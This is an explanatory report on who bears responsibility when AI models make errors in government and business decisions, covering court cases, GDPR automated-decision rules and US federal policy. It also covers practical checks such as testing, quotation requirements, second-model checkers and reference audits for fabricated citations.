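A court can reject a model's explanation even if it contains no invented facts. In February 2026 HHS moved to cut more than $600 million in public health grants to Illinois, California, Colorado and Minnesota, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the states' complaint, *State of Illinois v. Vought* (2026). The states argued that the real motive was political.

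In *Order* (2026), Judge Manish Shah used government emails and other documents to reconstruct how HHS came to end the grants. On 13 January President Trump announced that states with "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, would receive no federal payments from 1 February. On 4 February the White House budget office announced the cuts. The next day, HHS staff began developing a "path forward". They used an AI model to write text saying that the grants did not match the agency's priorities, and HHS later told the recipients that it was ending the grants.

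Shah concluded that the budget office had probably made the decision before HHS "could machine-generate its explanation". An agency breaks its duty to give reasons if its explanation looks contrived or doesn't match what the record shows about how it decided. Neither a more accurate model nor a human author would have helped, because the reasons came after the decision. The model made it easier to produce such reasons quickly.

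Shah blocked the instruction to target the four states and declared the steps taken to carry it out void. He refused to order payment under any grant, for the same jurisdictional reason that troubled Cooper, and left HHS free to make independent decisions about individual grants. The ruling is therefore narrower than some coverage suggests, such as Law & Crime's *'Appears contrived'*, which reported that he had barred the administration from depriving the states of the money. The record contained no formal memo, so he had to infer the instruction from circumstances. The government had not denied under oath that the instruction existed.

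The evidence that HHS had used a model came from the administrative record, which the government filed. In the NEH case, the government's first record left out ChatGPT. The duty to give reasons on a full record can expose a model's role, but only if the agency keeps the relevant documents and hands them over.

### A chatbot's promise to a customer

Companies have no comparable general duty to explain their decisions, but they may have to compensate customers they mislead. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for a partial refund within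 a week of the first booking. The airline refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Rivers (2024), deciding *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. A customer making such a claim must show that the company owed a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since a chatbot is just part of the company's website. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and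 fees.

The decision carries little legal weight, though it is often cited as a precedent for AI. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt's conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have run on a language model. The result may not depend on whether it did. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as a small step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools.

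Another company might have a better defence than Air Canada, which relied on contract terms that it failed to show the tribunal. The claim also required proof of carelessness, so a company that had thoroughly tested its chatbot and found one wrong answer in 10,000 could argue that it had taken reasonable care. If a court agreed, the customer would bear the loss.

Two weeks after the Canadian decision, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, also held a company responsible for false information published by its software. A business-information website had wrongly reported that a firm faced removal from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator argued that the process was fully automated, but the court reasoned that the operator had chosen to publish information that way. The software was not a language model, but the same reasoning would apply to one.

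Such rulings deter carelessness only if customers sue. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people the same wrong answer, each loses $650, and one in 50 wins a claim. The company pays $13,000 for an error that cost its customers $650,000. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and pursued the refund for 15 months, which few people would do for $650.

### Directors and consultants

Directors who act on a model's bad advice seldom have to pay for it personally. They owe their main duties to the company, not to its customers or staff, so usually only the company, or shareholders acting on its behalf, can sue them. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, rarely second-guess an honest business decision unless the directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves. Many companies' founding documents protect directors from damages even for gross negligence.

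Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert they chose with reasonable care. But the law refers to a "person", so a director who relied on ChatGPT could struggle to use this defence. In Australia, directors of the property group Centro relied on managers and auditors when they approved accounts that misclassified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt. A court held in 2011 that the directors had to read and understand the accounts themselves. A director who approved a budget after reading only a model's summary would be in a weak position under that ruling.

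Such cases need a plaintiff with a reason to bring them. In the Krafton dispute, the studio's side sued Krafton for breach of contract. A separate claim that Krafton's chief executive had failed in his own duties to the company by following ChatGPT's plan would be for Krafton or its shareholders to bring.

Consultants are easier to hold to account because they have a contract with their client. Under English and Australian law, they must generally use reasonable care and skill, and this duty is the same whether a model or a junior analyst invented a source in their report. It is harder for the client to prove a loss. If the client still accepts the report's conclusions, it may have lost little more than the difference in value between the work it paid for and the work it received.

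People outside the contract find it much harder to claim compensation. Since a 1963 case about a bank reference, English law has allowed some people to claim for careless advice they did not pay for. In 1990, in a case about company accounts, the House of Lords limited these claims largely to people who the adviser knew would rely on the advice for a particular purpose. A jobseeker who lost benefits because a department trusted a consultant's flawed report would probably not qualify.

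### Why the developer seldom pays

The model's developer is usually the party least directly connected to the harm. In its terms, it typically tells users to check the output and limits what it will pay them. A benefit claimant has not agreed to those terms, but to win damages she would have to show that the developer owed her a duty and that its carelessness caused her loss, even though an agency made the decision. Courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract.

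A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in one of the first American defamation cases about a chatbot. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. In 2025 the judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. The journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters could not show that it had harmed him. The ruling makes sense on those facts, but if warnings protect developers in general, responsibility for a false statement shifts to the user who passes it on.

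A good argument for this arrangement is that the organisation using the model knows the task, can test the model on its own files and decides how much checking to do, while OpenAI cannot know that someone will use ChatGPT to sort humanities grants. But only the developer can change how it trains the model, and if it never has to answer for wrong guesses, it has less reason to stop using tests that reward guessing.

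A supplier faces more legal risk if it takes over part of the decision. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software employers use to screen candidates, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

The EU has gone further by treating software as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. But it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss. A person harmed by a model's faulty medical advice might have a claim under it, while someone who wrongly lost a grant would not.

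### Harm that nobody has to put right

All these remedies depend on someone discovering the error, and the NEH grant holders discovered it only by suing. Someone who receives a standard refusal letter that gives a plausible reason has no cause to suspect that a model chose that reason, and a lawsuit would cost far more than most benefits are worth.

Even people who know about an error may be unable to challenge it. A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, which means showing that she has suffered or is about to suffer a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In the Hennepin case, the government called the plaintiffs "bystanders" to the new funding notices because most of them had not applied under the new terms. Cooper disagreed, since losing a fair chance to compete for money is itself an injury. A taxpayer who simply objected to a policy based on invented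 studies would usually have no such injury. A teenager who lost her classes would have a more personal complaint, but *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the government's lawyers described harm to outsiders as "indirect".

Some government documents may be impossible to challenge in court. Courts review an agency's action only if it is final, meaning that it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The "Make America Healthy Again" report, which cited non-existent studies, imposed no duties on anyone, so it would probably fail this test however much it influenced later policy. The Information Quality Act lets people ask an agency to correct what it publishes, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2006 that the Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information.

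When someone does pay for an error, the money goes to the client. Deloitte's refund went to the Australian government, not to jobseekers. Nobody has shown that the invented citations cost any jobseeker money, but if they had, the refund would not have compensated them.

### Automated decisions under European law

European law gives more direct rights to the person affected. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, she can give her side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. The organisation must also tell her that it makes automated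 decisions and give her meaningful information about the logic behind them, so she can learn that a machine was involved without suing.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by having an official approve each decision. European regulators say that a token check is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that even a reviewer with that authority and competence may accept most of the system's output.

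In 2023 the EU's highest court closed part of this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, Article 22 could cover a language model's label that officials nearly always follow, even if an official signs every letter.

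In 2025 the court also strengthened the right to an explanation. An automated credit check had prevented an Austrian woman from getting a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The court ruled that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. This standard is hard for a language model to meet. The model can always write a plausible reason for its answer, but that reason may not describe how the model reached it.

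Article 22 of the GDPR protects individuals, so it would not have helped the whaling museum whose grant ChatGPT flagged, and it does not cover a national policy with invented sources. The American duty to give reasons can cover policies and institutions, but people have to find out for themselves that a model was involved. The GDPR also allows people to claim compensation for financial loss or distress if an organisation breaks its rules, though they have to prove the damage.

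Britain kept these rules when it left the EU but relaxed them in a 2025 law. Organisations there can now make most significant decisions by machine alone, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision, let them contest it and provide a human review on request. The person affected therefore now has to start the process that may correct an error.

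## Checks that catch errors or limit the damage

An organisation that waits for complaints will find many of its errors late and some never, because the people affected often don't know that a model was involved. It can look for errors itself before it gives a model a task, while the model is producing text, when staff check the references, and after it issues a document or decision. Laws require some of these checks, but an organisation can also adopt them voluntarily. The evidence is strongest for checks on references, because it is usually easy to find out whether a cited work exists.

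### Choosing which tasks to give a model

The easiest protection is not to use a model for tasks where its errors would be serious, permanent and hard to spot. The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Task | Harm from an error | Can someone undo it? | Ease of checking | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline for an internal briefing | Low | Yes | Easy | Let staff use a model freely |
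| Small customer refunds | Low | Often | Easy | Automate, then audit a sample |
| Reference list for a policy paper | Moderate | Yes, before publication | Easy but slow | Look up every entry |
| Summary of a public consultation | Moderate | Yes, until the decision | Hard | Have someone read a sample of responses before seeing the summary |
| Refusal of a benefit | High | Not always in time | Hard if the file is long | Have an official decide from the file, and use a model only to find documents in it |
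| Binding text of a safety rule | Very high | Not after an accident | Hard | Have experts write it, and use a model only to look for inconsistencies |

The organisation should sort uses rather than products, because an employee may ask the same chatbot to write both a harmless email and a refusal letter.

### Testing on past cases

An office can test a model on a sample of its own closed cases to see how well it handles the office's forms, rules and abbreviations, which a published benchmark can't show. The office should draw the cases at random and decide in advance what counts as an error. Experienced staff should first recheck the old decisions, since some will be wrong. They can then grade the model's answers, counting serious errors separately from trivial ones. The Home Office did not separate them when it reported that 9% of its asylum summaries were faulty.

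A small test can expose a poor tool. If 9% of a tool's summaries are faulty, a random sample of 30 has a 94% chance of including at least one faulty summary. Showing that a tool is very good takes a larger test. By the statistical "rule of three", a tool that makes no errors in *n* cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

The rule follows from the probability that a model with a true error rate of *p* gets through *n* independent tests without an error, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 tests, the limit is 1%, because a model that gets one case in 100 wrong will still get 300 in a row right about 5% of the time. To rule out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the office would need about 3,000 tests without an error.

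An overall result is also a poor guide to how the model handles unusual cases. If one claimant in 20 is self-employed, a random sample of 300 will contain only about 15 of them. Even if the model gets all 15 right, its error rate for self-employed claimants could be as high as 18%. An office that cares about a small group should test extra cases from that group.

People should do the final grading, because the result can depend heavily on which model grades the answers. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used three models to judge the same automatic repairs. The measured reduction in the share of answers containing a hallucination was 28 percentage points with one judge and 1.5 points with another.

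Test results also go out of date as models change. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to write legal documents. About 25% of the early models' case citations were invented or mismatched. That share fell to 1.23% in mid-2024 but was 6.57% for the later GPT-5.1. An office that switched to a newer model without retesting could have got more errors.

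A model's performance can change even when its name does not. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models detect invented references. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine references in May and 15.4% in a repeat test through the same online service in September. Changing only the wording of the instructions moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. An office should therefore keep its test cases and rerun them at regular intervals and after any change to the model or the instructions.

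### Supplying the source documents

A model makes fewer errors when it answers from user-supplied documents than when it relies on its training alone, but estimates of how many errors remain vary widely. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers (30%) about supplied documents contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that gives citations. Each tool gave only 10 to 15 answers, so these rates are very rough.

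In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), models searched company accounts and health records for findings. Most models reported no facts that they could not have obtained from the data. On average, 4.1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's findings contained such facts, as did under 1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The share of whole reports with an error would be higher, because a report can contain many findings.

One of the remaining errors could easily occur in a benefits office. A database query had cut short a patient's list of medicines, and models filled the gap with plausible guesses, adding other drugs that people with that diagnosis usually take.

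Models are also prone to invent an answer when the documents don't contain one. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on a measure of how well it read documents totalling about 128,000 tokens, or word fragments, but it invented an answer 30.4% of the time when asked about someone or something that did not exist. Most models invented more when given more text. An office testing a model should therefore include questions the documents don't answer, such as what a tenants' association said about noise when it never mentioned the subject.

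A search system that chooses the documents can fail too. *SoK* (2026), a review of such systems, cites legal research tools that hallucinated in up to a third of cases, although their vendors had suggested otherwise. The search may return passages that are on topic but don't answer the question, or passages that contradict each other. A model that works in many steps may treat an early mistake as a fact in later steps. Supplying the source doesn't prevent exaggeration either, since the models that overgeneralised medical studies had been given the text.

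### Requiring a quotation for every claim

An office can tell the model to quote the passage that supports each claim. Ordinary software can then check whether the quotation appears in the source, at almost no cost and without another model's judgment. If Deloitte had given the model the court order and run this check, it would have caught the words that its report falsely attributed to a judge.

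A genuine quotation may support only part of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked them 222 clinical questions. Claude Opus 5 supplied a word-for-word quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, as rated by another model that the researchers had validated against human judgments. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

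Most of the remaining quotations supported only part of the claim. In an invented example, a model writes that people over 40 with diabetes should take a certain drug daily, and quotes a sentence recommending the drug for people with diabetes. The quotation is real, but it doesn't support the age limit or the daily use.

When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, they found full support for 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims. A reader who saw only the original quotations would have had to open the guideline to learn this, which the quotations were supposed to make unnecessary.

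A reviewer may see quotation marks and not check whether the quotation supports the claim. The dermatology doctors who thought a source supported a model's wrong answer usually accepted the answer. A reviewer should therefore compare each detail of the claim with the quotation. This comparison will not reveal what the model left out, such as an objection, because there is no quotation to check.

### Letting the model decline to answer

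Letting a model answer "I don't know" can prevent some errors, but an office needs two figures to judge whether this works. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions the model answers, and risk as the share of those answers that are wrong. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 questions and gets 80 of those wrong has 80% coverage and 10% risk.

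A model's error rate can look low because the model often refuses to answer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested whether five models recommended software packages that don't exist. GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the requests. Its error rate was the lowest of the five as a share of all outputs, including refusals (2.15%), but the highest as a share of the packages it named (5.02%).

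Getting the model to decline the right questions is harder. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites research in which large models tended to give wrong answers instead of abstaining when the documents were insufficient. It also cites evidence that a model's stated confidence does not reliably indicate whether it is right.

Asking a model to check its own answer can help identify errors. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small model answered science questions, and the researchers kept the 80% of answers in which it seemed most confident. Of the answers they kept, 36.9% were wrong when they judged confidence by the probabilities of the words in the answer, and 27.1% were wrong when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. On questions about common misconceptions, asking the model reduced the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%,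 and another way of using the word probabilities did better than asking.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) tested a separate program that decides whether to show a model's answer. On one set of trivia questions, the program let through more answers with fewer errors, but the researchers did not find that it abstained reliably across both question sets. An office would have to test any such program on its own cases.

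Declining also creates work for staff, who have to handle the unanswered cases. If a model declines 200 of 1,000 files, those files are likely to be harder than average and so to take more than a fifth of the time staff would have needed for all 1,000.

### Using a second model as a checker

A second model can check every output, which staff usually can't, but it also raises false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), researchers audited the claims that an automatic checker had flagged in medical answers. Depending on the set-up, only 44.7% to 50.6% of the flagged claims were real hallucinations, so a hospital relying on the checker's count would have thought it had about twice as many as it did.

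A second model also adds less protection than its miss rate suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Imagine two checkers that each miss 10% of errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 10% × 10%, or 1%. If their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the miss rate of each. With a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 0.01 + (0.39 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.5%. Out of 1,000 errors, 45 would get past both checkers, not 10.

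The figure of 0.39 comes from a test of nine leading models by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The models had to judge whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which resembles checking whether a source supports a claim. Kohli calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *k* is the number of models. For nine models, the result is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. But Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many statements on which people disagreed. The correlation may be different for plain factual errors.

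A second model can repeat the first one's errors even if it comes from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

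More accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies. A strong model that checks another strong model's writing may therefore be most likely to miss the errors that remain. More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family or the style of the instructions did not eliminate the shared errors.

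A second model is still useful, since a miss rate of 4.5% is less than half of 10%. It should be more useful if it has information the first model lacked. A checker that reads only the first model's summary can't notice an omission, but one that also reads the original documents might. A program that looks up references in a database is likely to make different mistakes from a language model.

### Three questions about a reference

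A reviewer has to check that each cited work exists, contains the cited information, and is strong enough to support the claim.

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a procedure for checking whether a cited work exists. The reviewer follows the link or identifier if there is one and otherwise searches for the title. She treats the work as non-existent if she finds no trace of it, or if she finds a similar work but at least two important details, such as the title and the authors, don't match the citation.

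Software can do much of this, but it often mistakes real works for fakes. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five reference checkers on 104 references, 33 of them invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged only 20 but missed 15 of the faulty ones.

False alarms make up a larger share of flags when fakes are rare. In the September test by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 91.6% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 16.1% of genuine ones. In a batch of 1,000 references with 20 fakes, it would flag about 18 fakes and 158 genuine works, so only about one in ten flagged references would be fake. Staff would still save time by looking up 176 references instead of 1,000, but about two fakes would get through.

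Giving a model access to databases did not automatically help. When GPT-5.1 could search three of them, it caught 96.7% of the faulty references but wrongly flagged 47.8% of the genuine ones, because it tended to treat a missing entry in a single database as proof that the reference was invented. When the researchers ran a conventional look-up program first and passed only the unresolved references to a model, they caught 99.0% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones. They regard this as the best case because they developed the program alongside the test. Policy papers would probably produce more false alarms, because they often cite government reports and other works that academic databases leave out.

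Checking whether a source says what an author claims requires opening the source. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from court briefs and had GPT-5 look for them using legal databases. It caught 84.4% of the errors overall, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms implies that only about four in ten of its flags were right. The model took about 15 steps per excerpt and could not always access the rulings or page numbers it needed.

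None of these tools tests whether a source is strong enough. A study may exist and say what the author claims but cover only 40 people in one town. The reviewer has to ask whom the researchers studied, what they compared and whether other studies disagree, so she needs to know the subject.

### An audit of 97.1 million references

In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They examined 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had a suitable identifier, such as a PubMed number.

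CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes a procedure for detecting fake references. A program retrieved the database record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the details in the paper. It then removed false alarms, such as abbreviated titles, and searched four databases for the remaining works. The team counted a reference as an error if the work turned up under another identifier, and as fabricated if it turned up nowhere.

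An audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. One paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit can't show how the references arose. The researchers suspect uncritical use of language models, but they also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as possible causes.

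About 91% of the references that the program labelled as fabricated really were (its precision). If this holds for the whole audit, about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged are genuine. The team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the program found. To do so, someone would have to look up by hand references that the program had passed. Even if one in 1,000 of these were fake, the checker would have to look up 1,000 to expect to find one.

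The audit may well have missed a large share of fabricated references. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so many fakes may be among the 28.5 million references that the team left out. In late 2025 the audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or about 0.01% of all references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for titles instead of identifiers and measured how far the share of untraceable references had risen above its level before language models. They estimated that 0.27% of references in papers in the same archive in August 2025 were fabricated, more than 20 times the audit's rate. Their figure could include some genuine works that databases lack, but such works would have to make up nearly all of it for the two estimates to agree.

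Zhao and colleagues also estimated that 78.8% of non-existent citations in papers submitted to arXiv, a large online archive of research papers, got past its moderators. They then followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to journal publication, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. But arXiv's moderators don't set out to check references, and peer reviewers seldom check them systematically.

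Dedicated checks can catch errors that reviewers miss. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, found references to non-existent works in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted. This finding does not show how many such references the checks missed, or whether authors became more careful afterwards.

### How many references to look up

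A spot check is a poor way to clear a short list. In South Africa's draft AI policy, with six invented references out of 67, looking up ten at random would have found a fake only 64% of the time. For 20 references, the chance is

1 − C(61, 20) / C(67, 20) ≈ 89%.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six invented references, someone would have to look up 26 of the 67 at random. If only one reference were invented, checking 20 would find it just 30% of the time. Checking all 67 at three minutes each would find all six and take less than three and a half hours, which is little time for a national policy.

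Random samples are more useful for estimating how common errors are across many documents. A ministry that publishes 500 reports a year could look up 300 references drawn at random from all the reports. If it found no fakes, it could estimate by the rule of three that fewer than about 1% of all the references were fake, but any particular report could still be full of fakes.

### Keeping records and naming someone responsible

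There is much less evidence for the checks that come after release. Individual cases show what can go wrong without them, but no controlled trials seem to have compared organisations with and without logs, a named signatory or a gradual introduction.

A log should record the model and its version, the instructions, the documents supplied, the output, any changes that staff made and who approved the result. It makes errors easier to trace, though it doesn't catch them. West Midlands Police took more than two months to establish that an invented football match had come from Copilot, which a searchable log could have shown in minutes. A log can also limit the damage. If a faulty instruction affected 3,000 of an office's 50,000 letters, staff can use the log to find and reopen those 3,000 instead of checking all 50,000 or waiting for complaints.

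Logs may contain medical or financial details that an organisation has to protect, and opponents in a lawsuit may obtain the logs. But an organisation that keeps no logs loses the evidence that could show it acted reasonably.

The office should also name a person to sign each document or class of decisions. Her signature is more useful if it certifies something specific, such as that she opened every source, than if it only approves the document. She needs enough time to do these checks and the authority to refuse to sign.

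Personal responsibility has not kept fabricated citations out of court. American lawyers sign their filings, and judges have punished some of them for citing invented cases since 2023. Yet Liu and colleagues found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number was still growing. Some came from people without a lawyer, who may not know that a model can invent cases. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the penalties.

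### Introducing a tool gradually and auditing a sample

An office can limit the harm from a bad tool by trying it on a few cases first. Suppose an office sends 1,000 letters a week and adopts a model that gets 2% of them wrong. If it switches completely and complaints reveal the problem after four weeks, it will have sent about 80 wrong letters. If it instead starts with 50 letters a week and staff compare each one with the file before sending it, there is an 87% chance that the first 100 letters will include at least one error. At 15 minutes a letter, checking those 100 takes 25 hours over two weeks.

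The office can then give the model more cases as long as the error rate stays below a limit set in advance. It should keep the old process available so it can switch back. Early results may be too favourable, because managers tend to start with simple cases and staff pay more attention to a new tool.

Once the tool is handling every case, someone other than the usual reviewers should check a random sample each month to estimate how many errors the reviewers miss. A manager can also test the reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many they catch, as long as the manager removes any they miss before the letters go out.

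Two people can also check the same documents separately to estimate how many errors they both missed. If the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists, they have found 14 in total. The second person found 8 of the first person's 12, or two-thirds. If her 10 errors are also two-thirds of all the errors, there are about 15, and both people missed about one. The true number is probably higher, because people, like models, tend to miss the same subtle errors.

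### Objections and corrections

The people affected by a decision sometimes know facts that no reviewer has, so the office should tell them that it used a model, give the reason for the decision and name someone who can change it. That person needs access to the log as well as the final letter. Complaints are a biased sample of the errors. Someone who receives too little money may object, but someone who receives too much probably won't, and a person who doesn't understand the letter may do nothing. So an office with few complaints still needs to audit a random sample of decisions.

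When the office confirms an error in a published document, it should say what was wrong, what it changed and whether any conclusion depended on the error. Scientific publishers seldom correct errors quickly. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit.

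Editors disagree about the remedy. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a commentary by two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They argue that authors are responsible for everything in a paper and that retractions would make others check more carefully. Topaz thinks a correction is enough when one or two false references are incidental to the findings, but he would retract a paper whose conclusions depend on them. Incidental cases may be common, since 91% of the affected papers had no more than two false references. His approach is fairer to authors and preserves sound results, but someone has to work out what each reference supported.

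Some institutions also penalise authors. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that arXiv threatens a one-year ban for unchecked model output, including invented sources. A ban may deter carelessness, but it doesn't help readers who have already relied on the paper. According to the University of Eastern Finland, other articles had already cited some of the fabricated references, and some appeared in systematic reviews that inform patient care. Correcting the original paper doesn't remove the references from those articles, so the publisher also has to tell the authors who cited it.

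## What government rules, contracts and insurers require

Most checks that catch a model's errors are voluntary. Governments make some compulsory, but usually only when a system helps decide something about a particular person or organisation. A department that uses a model to draft a national policy may therefore have fewer specific duties than one that uses it to screen job applicants.

### The American "principal basis" test

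The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for US federal agencies. Its main memo on AI, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025), attaches special duties to "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as someone's rights, health or access to a government programme. The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including judging benefit claims, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers and screening candidates for federal jobs. An agency can override the presumption if an official explains why in writing.

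An agency must test a high-impact system and write an impact assessment before using it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer affected people human review and a chance to appeal. The agency must stop using any system that does not comply. Small pilots are exempt, the agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, and the memo does not cover national security systems.

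The memo sets no fines and gives the public no rights, so a claimant cannot sue just because an agency skipped the tests. OMB relies largely on agencies to report on themselves.

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply with AI risk management requirements. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems and taken four others out of use. The Department of Energy had relabelled two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact, which exempted them. Five departments, including Health and Human Services and Transportation, had neither replied nor published an updated inventory. Transportation planned to draft regulations with Gemini.

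Relabelling can be correct, since Copilot mostly helps staff with routine office work. But the test gives agencies a lot of discretion. By Brookings' count, they labelled 445 uses as high-impact in 2025, or 12.3% of the total. They decided that another 110 were not high-impact, even though these fell into categories presumed to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. She thought asking whether the AI was part of the decision-making process would be much easier.

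In August 2026, the federal personnel office tried to clarify when a model's output counts as a principal basis for a hiring decision. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) bases the test on what actually supplies the justification for the decision. If an official reads an application herself and decides on that basis, a model's summary of it is generally not a principal basis. If she merely ratifies the summary, it is a principal basis, even though she signed the decision. Similarly, an official who adopts a model's draft job description without a substantive, documented review turns a low-risk use into a high-impact one.

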